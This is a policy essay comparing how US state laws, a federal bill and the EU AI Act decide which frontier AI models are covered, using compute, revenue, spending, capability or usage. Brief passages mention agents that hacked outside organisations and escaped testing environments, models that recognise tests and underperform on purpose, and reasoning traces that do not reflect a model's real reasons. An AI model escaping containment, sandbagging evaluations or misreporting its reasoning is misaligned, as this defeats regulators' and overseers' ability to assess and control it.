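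Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The act uses the same two tests as California's law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight one requirement that the other states' rules lack, an annual audit by an independent third party. The act bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer.

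| Law | Model test | Company test | Duties of every frontier developer | Further duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Release reports; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Public risk plan; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Release reports; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a filed statement of ownership and a share of the regulator's costs |
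| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Release reports; incident reports within 72 hours; protection for whistleblowers | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish their risk plans.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that states would define compute differently, but these three have nearly identical definitions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that legal definitions of frontier models may still diverge further.

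### What the compute line still decides

A company has to meet both the compute test and the revenue test to become a large frontier developer, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies that qualify. That helps as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10^26 operations, because those with less than $500 million in revenue will have only the lighter duties. The revenue test doesn't help the laws cover capable models that take little compute. DeepSeek-R1's total was less than 4 percent of 10^26 operations, so if it were a company's largest model, the state laws wouldn't apply to that company even if it earned $50 billion a year.

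The compute threshold also limits which of a company's models the duties cover. A large developer's risk plan must cover its frontier models, but the laws don't require a release report for a smaller model like o1-mini if its training stays below 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents involving such models but don't require it. A developer could therefore train a huge model for internal use, sell only a distilled version that falls below the threshold, and have duties only for the huge model.

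California's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect employees who work on these risks at a frontier developer and report a catastrophic danger from any general-purpose model. That comes close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because once the company qualifies, the protection doesn't depend on how much compute went into the model. The equivalent section in Illinois covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models, though employees there can also report other violations of the act.

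The state laws address models that a company keeps to itself. They apply to a developer once it starts training, and a large developer must assess the risks of using its frontier models internally. It must also send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a change made to SB 53 before it passed removed the assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. State officials may therefore learn something about the risks of a secret model, but the laws don't require the full disclosure of abilities and plans that Ord wants.

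In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough compute to cross the threshold, or intends to. A small company that downloads a model someone else trained with 10^26 operations and trains it further with a little reinforcement learning therefore doesn't appear to qualify, however dangerous the result. The Illinois wording is slightly different and leaves this less clear.

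In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue line. A startup with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue has to report a serious incident, but it wouldn't face those penalties if it didn't.

California could eventually change both tests. The Department of Technology will advise on them every year, but the legislature would have to make any change. Under the law, "frontier developer" should cover developers that really are at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced ones. New York's new AI office will suggest updates to the state's law every year from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same for Illinois from 2029.

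### Spending tests in Congress

At least one federal bill from 2026 uses research spending as a trigger. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft put binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft's definitions largely in line with those of the states.

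Obernolte introduced a different bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the line at 10^26 operations but adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

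The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out each tier's duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish release reports and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need a public risk plan and an annual audit. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed organization to check continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

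The bill's strongest power, however, depends only on the compute threshold, not on the developer's size. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The Secretary could not suspend an equally dangerous model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, because it would fall below the threshold.

A new Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the thresholds, though such improvements are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If another model like R1 appeared, the official couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

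LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

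### Revenue, research and danger

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. The state laws count all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a 10^26 model to answer customers' questions would have the full set of duties, while a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have only the lighter ones. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company that passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January.

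The best defense of the revenue test is that it is meant to identify companies that can afford more paperwork, while the compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous. California's instructions to its Department of Technology describe the large category as one for companies with ample resources. Ability to pay is a sensible reason to limit costly duties such as audits to large companies, but a weaker reason to limit civil penalties to them, because reporting a serious incident isn't very expensive.

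Research spending is more closely related to what a company can build, and counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample does, avoids the delay. But rules must then specify which spending counts, instead of which operations count. If researchers divide their time between a general-purpose model and software for self-driving cars, how much of their pay counts? If a data center trains models at night and serves customers during the day, how much of its cost is research? The FRONTIER Act settles one such question by counting money when a company pays or owes it, even if its accountants spread the cost over several years. The bill also counts spending on security and safety testing, so a developer that spends more on them could reach a higher tier sooner.

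These questions are more familiar than those about compute, since companies already divide costs for tax and financial reports. They also matter less if the threshold is far from what most companies spend. A developer that spends $8 billion a year is above a $1 billion threshold however it divides its researchers' time.

Companies might also try to split up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that judges can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company set up to avoid its obligations, and that banking rules treat businesses under common control as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious. The state laws already combine the revenue of affiliates, including those a developer controls directly.

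The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would exclude a subsidiary the developer owns directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake. None of these definitions would treat two independent companies as affiliates just because they worked together, for example if one did the pre-training and the other added reinforcement learning. But New York and Illinois count a "group of persons acting in concert" as one developer, which might cover some partnerships.

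Covering a large company whose models are harmless is a smaller problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules to help governments learn about risks before anyone can say exactly which models are dangerous, so the rules would inevitably cover some models that turn out to be safe. If the main duty is to disclose tests and precautions, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to comply. Covering such a company would be a bigger problem if the rules required a license or constant inspections, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be.

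Four invented companies show how the tests differ. Assume that revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years.

| Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Largest model | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| $10 million | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only | Covered |
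| $1 billion | $2 billion | 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| $10 million | $50 million | 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The sample test does better in the second and third rows, where a company invests heavily but has little revenue or needs little compute for its best model. No test covers the company in the last row, even if its model is as capable as the other companies' models.

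That gap is the most serious objection to company-based rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer. They suggest that if a small number of firms behind the frontier could build a certain kind of dangerous system, a separate company-based rule might cover those firms. If the ability spread more widely, governments might consider strict limits on who can own or use powerful models, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in strengthening society's defenses, partly by using the most advanced AI. They still want special rules for the leading companies, since new dangers such as skilled deception by AI agents may appear there first. California's legislature also acknowledged the gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies may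 one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

How soon that happens depends on what it costs to build a dangerous model. Caputo (2025) explains that the growth of pre-training let governments concentrate on the few large companies with the resources for it. A spending test also works only if capable models require heavy spending. But a company that starts from a free, openly published model can skip the cost of pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour, it could repeat the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 thousands of times before its spending reached $1 billion.

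## Could tested ability or computation at the time of use be the trigger?

Neither a compute threshold nor a spending test will cover a small company that builds a capable model cheaply. A law could instead apply based on what the model can do, or on how much computation people use when they run it. Ability is the more direct measure, and European law already lets the Commission act on it. But a model's test results depend on how long it runs, so a law based on ability has to specify how to test.

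### Designation below the European threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, using more than 10^25 operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, so a very capable model below the threshold is legally already in the systemic-risk category. But the European Commission doesn't expect developers below the threshold to notify it or take on the extra safety duties unless it has designated their model.

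The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024):

- **Size:** the number of parameters, the amount and quality of training data, and the training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use.
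- **Inputs and outputs:** whether the model handles text, images, biological sequences or other material.
- **Performance:** benchmark results, the range of tasks it can do without more training, how autonomously it works, and which tools it can use.
- **Reach:** the number of registered users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, the Act presumes a high impact on the market.

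The annex does not assign weights to these criteria. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it could designate a fairly small model because it is an unusually good agent. It could have designated DeepSeek-R1 on the basis of test results close to o1's. Because the Commission treats a developer's later versions of a model as the same model, designating R1 would presumably have covered DeepSeek-V3 too, even though V3 was much weaker at mathematics.

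The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says that a simple majority of the panel, which has up to 60 members, can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and test the model. A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026, covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

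As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model this way. Neither the July guide to the panel nor the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a designation. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, so a designation should become public. The developer of a designated model could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

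The Commission can use designation to cover another model like R1, but only after someone has noticed the model and argued for designating it. Until then, the developer can't be sure whether the extra duties will apply.

### A score for high-impact capabilities

A published test would make designation more predictable. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes such a test. It is one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released in October 2025, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

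The method combines several benchmarks into one score. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. The researchers interpret this combination as general ability. Using results from more than 30 models on four tests, they got:

Score = 3.27 G + 2.60 M + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

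Here G, M, L and H are the results on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, as fractions between 0 and 1. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a standard mathematics test, and HumanEval has short programming problems. A regulator would choose a reference model on the border of the category and use its score as the threshold. The study's example is GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

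R1 would probably have passed this threshold easily, although it fell below the compute threshold. Its 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond contributes 2.34 to the score, so it would have needed a weighted average of only about 57 percent on the other three tests.

Most developers wouldn't have to run every test. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative minimums of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that passed both steps would take the full set, which would add two tests of agents, one on repairing software and one on building machine-learning systems. The researchers suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

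These steps address much of the objection, made in Transformer in 2024, that testing every new model would burden startups, because most developers already run MMLU-Pro and a weak model would need no further testing.

The score measures general ability rather than danger, though. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that coding tests wouldn't help assess biological abilities. A specialized model such as ESM3, which designs proteins, would presumably fail the first step whatever risk it posed. The researchers also warn that the statistical pattern could change as new models and benchmarks appear.

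### What tests can miss

A developer can estimate compute in advance but can't test abilities until there is a model. Unfinished versions can be tested, but abilities can rise quickly late in training, as R1-Zero's did during reinforcement learning, and security against theft has to be in place before they do. Even tests of a finished model may miss some abilities, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* acknowledges that a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after it is on the market.

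Testing can itself also be dangerous. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If the rules applied to a model only after it passed a test, any rules on running that test safely would come too late.

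Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025 and didn't expect MMLU-Pro to last long. They recommend reviewing the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. That schedule would be demanding for the Commission, which has not yet changed the single compute threshold in Article 51. Each revision could also move an unchanged model into or out of the category.

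A developer that wants to avoid the rules could train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run the tests poorly. The study suggests using hidden questions, looking for suspicious patterns in the results, and relying on whistleblowers. If the regulator got a better result by the same method, the regulator's result would count. The study also expects companies to avoid low scores because they are bad for business. That makes sense for a model on sale, but a company has no such reason to avoid low scores for a model it keeps for internal use.

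The model itself may recognize that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Whistleblowers are little help if nobody at the company knows this has happened. Hidden questions stop a model from memorizing answers, but it may still recognize them as test questions.

Developers also have a lot of freedom in deciding what a test result means. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule makes them disclose these choices as decisions. It proposes a public classification of such choices that would still leave the choices to developers. This would help regulators compare results from different companies, though regulators would still have to decide which results were good enough.

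### One model on both sides of a line

Suppose a law covered every model that solved at least 80 percent of the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, which solved 75.7 percent with the smaller of its two token budgets and 87.5 percent with the larger. The law would cover the same model when tested with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

The same thing can happen with a measure closer to the dangers lawmakers had in mind. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a larger token budget raised the length of cybersecurity task the best recent models could manage from about 2 hours to about 14. If the law set the threshold at an eight-hour working day, whether those models crossed it would depend on the token budget.

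A much smaller difference could change a model's status under the score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Take an invented model with 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 50 percent on MATH level 5 and 90 percent on HumanEval:

| Result on GPQA Diamond | Total score | Above the example threshold of 0.99? |
|---|---|---|
| 42%, with short reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| 46%, with longer reasoning | 1.01 | Yes |

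The study specifies how to run the question-and-answer tests. The model should reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and the developer should average three runs on most of the tests. But the instructions don't set a number of tokens, so a developer whose model has low-effort and high-effort settings could choose the low one.

The researchers argue that they need only the differences between models, not each model's best possible performance. That works if all the models gain about equally from extra tokens. In the AI Security Institute's tests, older models often stopped improving sooner than newer ones, so even the models' ranking could depend on the token budget.

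Ord suggests basing thresholds on ability tests that assume a large budget, which EU law allows but California's SB 53 doesn't. A regulator would still have to choose the budget, perhaps the amount a serious attacker might spend on a task. o3 could have used its larger setting on a budget of $5,000 per puzzle but not on $1,000. But as chips get cheaper, the same money buys more computation, so an old model could cross the threshold years after its release.

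The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, already deals with part of this problem. According to Ord, the Code requires developers to account for test-time compute. The European Commission also lists passages in the Code that cover models' autonomous abilities and their use as agents. So testing a model only on quick answers isn't enough if people will use it for long tasks.

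But these parts of the Code apply to models already in the systemic-risk category. The developer of a model like R1, trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, wouldn't have to run the long tests that might show the model belongs there. The Commission could run them itself if it already had a reason to examine the model.

### A lower line for reasoning models

Compute thresholds could also account for longer reasoning. Ord describes a rule with two thresholds. One would cover every model with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training. The other, perhaps at 10^24, would cover only models later trained to use a lot of computation when they answer.

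| Model | Pre-training operations | Trained for long reasoning? | Current EU threshold | Ord's two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Partly | Not covered | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Not covered | Covered |
| GPT-4o | About 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Not covered |
| Grok 4 | About 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered |

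Unlike a single threshold, Ord's rule can cover R1 without covering GPT-4o, because it takes into account what each developer did after pre-training.

Developers would report their pre-training compute and say whether they had trained the model for long reasoning. They would know the compute before training began, but might not decide whether to add reasoning training until months later. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations would come under the rule when its developer started to train it to reason.

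The rule would need to define that training. Requiring a minimum amount of reinforcement learning would miss Phi-4-reasoning, which had almost none and learned mostly from another model's solutions. DeepSeek-V3 is harder to classify, because DeepSeek trained it partly on material from a reasoning model but released it as an ordinary assistant. Ord concedes that having two thresholds would add complexity and blur the clear boundary that makes compute thresholds useful.

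As more developers train their models to reason, the lower threshold would come to apply to most new models. At the 2024 price of roughly $70 million for 10^26 operations, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many startups can afford. The rule might therefore cover many small developers.

Ord's lower line would still miss some capable models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more computation to run a model. Ord's lower line mainly addresses the last of these. A model with less than 10^24 operations of its own pre-training would escape both lines, even if it had learned to reason from a much stronger model.

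### Giving some operations more weight

A law could keep a single threshold and count the more productive stages of training more heavily:

Weighted total = pre-training operations + w × reinforcement learning operations

Developers would measure both quantities, and the regulator would set the weight w. No constant value suits both R1-Zero and Grok 4, so w would have to fall as the amount of reinforcement learning grew.

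To set those weights, researchers would have to train and test many models with different amounts of each stage, then repeat the work as methods improved. Companies have the chips and detailed records to do this, but they also have an interest in the result. A developer also couldn't calculate its weighted total until it had planned its reinforcement learning, which may be well after pre-training has begun.

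The weights would also give developers a reason to change their training methods. If reinforcement learning counted a hundred times as much as imitation, a company near the threshold could train its model on another model's worked solutions and get much of the same improvement while adding far less to its weighted total. Because researchers would use benchmarks to set the weights, the total would also be subject to the problems of saturation and test budgets. A regulator with good enough test data to set the weights could use that data to judge the models directly.

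Ansari describes a broader proposal by Watson to weigh several sources of ability together instead of relying on compute. This could cover more ways to improve a model, but each additional factor would need its own weight.

### Counting users

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object that compute thresholds can violate technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favor one technical approach over another without good reason. A threshold does this when it treats two equally capable models differently because one took more operations to train. Their paper is from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

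They also worry that companies and officials will spend their effort counting operations, or gaming the count, instead of examining the risks. They think the Act's drafters preferred covering too many models to covering too few. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, but under the Act, a developer's arguments should exclude a model above it only "exceptionally."

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple measure. It doesn't depend on how the developer built the model, it is harder to manipulate, and a model with more users exposes more people to its failures. Developers could count their registered users, though only after release. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the studies for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how many people interact directly with a model. It focuses on risks such as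 bias, which can do widespread harm through a popular model even if the model is far from the frontier.

The number of users is a better trigger than training compute for harms like bias, but a poor one for the dangers that led governments to adopt compute thresholds, because a single person could use a model to attack a power grid. A model that a company keeps to itself has no registered users, and nobody can reliably count the people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

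A trigger based on the total computation a model uses after release would have much the same weakness. A chatbot that gives 50 million people 1,000 tokens each per day uses 50 billion tokens daily. A long attempt at a cyberattack might use 100 million tokens, or 0.2 percent of that daily total. The popular chatbot would therefore meet the trigger long before a model used by only a few attackers.

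Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gains experience. They argue that so few companies develop models with potential systemic risk that officials should be able to judge each one on better evidence. Epoch AI's list partly supports this, since its 33 models above 10^25 came from only 12 developers. But officials already know about those 12, and judging companies individually doesn't help them find another developer whose model is just as capable but took far less compute.

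### Monitoring how people use models

Some proposals focus on how much computation a model can use for each request. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. In high-risk uses, developers would also keep the model's full written reasoning for auditors. Signed technical specifications and usage logs would let outsiders check the declared budget. The developer would know the budget by the time it released the model.

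The proposed declaration covers a single call to the model, but an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per call, 300 calls could use 9.6 million tokens. A limit per task would be more informative, though the company running the model can't always tell which calls belong to the same task.

Caparelli Piochi also suggests that running agents can take far more computation in total than training the model did. This can be true of all customers' use combined, but probably not of a single task. Even generating 10 billion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of its pre-training compute. A threshold on the scale of training compute would therefore be far too high to pick out individual tasks.

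Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led the model to its answer. An auditor could read all the reasoning that was kept and still miss the real reason. The proposals also don't cover a small model that has learned a larger one's abilities through distillation and doesn't need long reasoning to use them.

Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring. Ansari finds that the main compute thresholds do not cover computation at the time of use, and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to identify customers who rent chips for advanced AI development, much as banks identify theirs. Heim and colleagues also propose that cloud companies keep records, check claims and help enforce the rules. The same companies often supply the chips that run finished models. But everyday use is spread across an enormous number of small requests,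 many of them sent by software, whereas a large training run is one long job for a single customer.

A cloud company could protect privacy by counting a customer's tokens without reading them. But the count would reveal little about what the customer was doing, because an agent rebuilding a large program can use as many tokens as one attacking a network. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the requests, which may contain medical questions, legal advice or trade secrets, and most senders would have done nothing wrong. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to compute rules, and argues that these are greater for individual requests than for training runs. The law on this kind of monitoring is also less developed than the technology.

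Customers could avoid attention by splitting their work between accounts or companies. Ord notes that computation at the time of use is easier to spread across many data centers than training is. That makes customer checks, data center monitoring and chip export controls less effective.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to monitor. Caparelli Piochi would replace the declared budget for these models with information in their documentation, but this wouldn't limit what users did. Ansari's survey cites Alexander's argument that highly capable, efficient open models make controls on a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes's conclusion that restricting open models without controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

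Ord expects heavy test-time compute to make open models somewhat less important overall, because someone who downloads one for free still has to pay to run it. That cost would discourage a business with millions of customers more than a person who needs only a few good answers. At 10 percent of an H100's peak speed, generating 50 million tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 10 chip-hours, or $20 at $2 an hour. A newer model's answers might still be improving after that many tokens, although an older model's might stop improving long before. A $20 chip rental would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary use.
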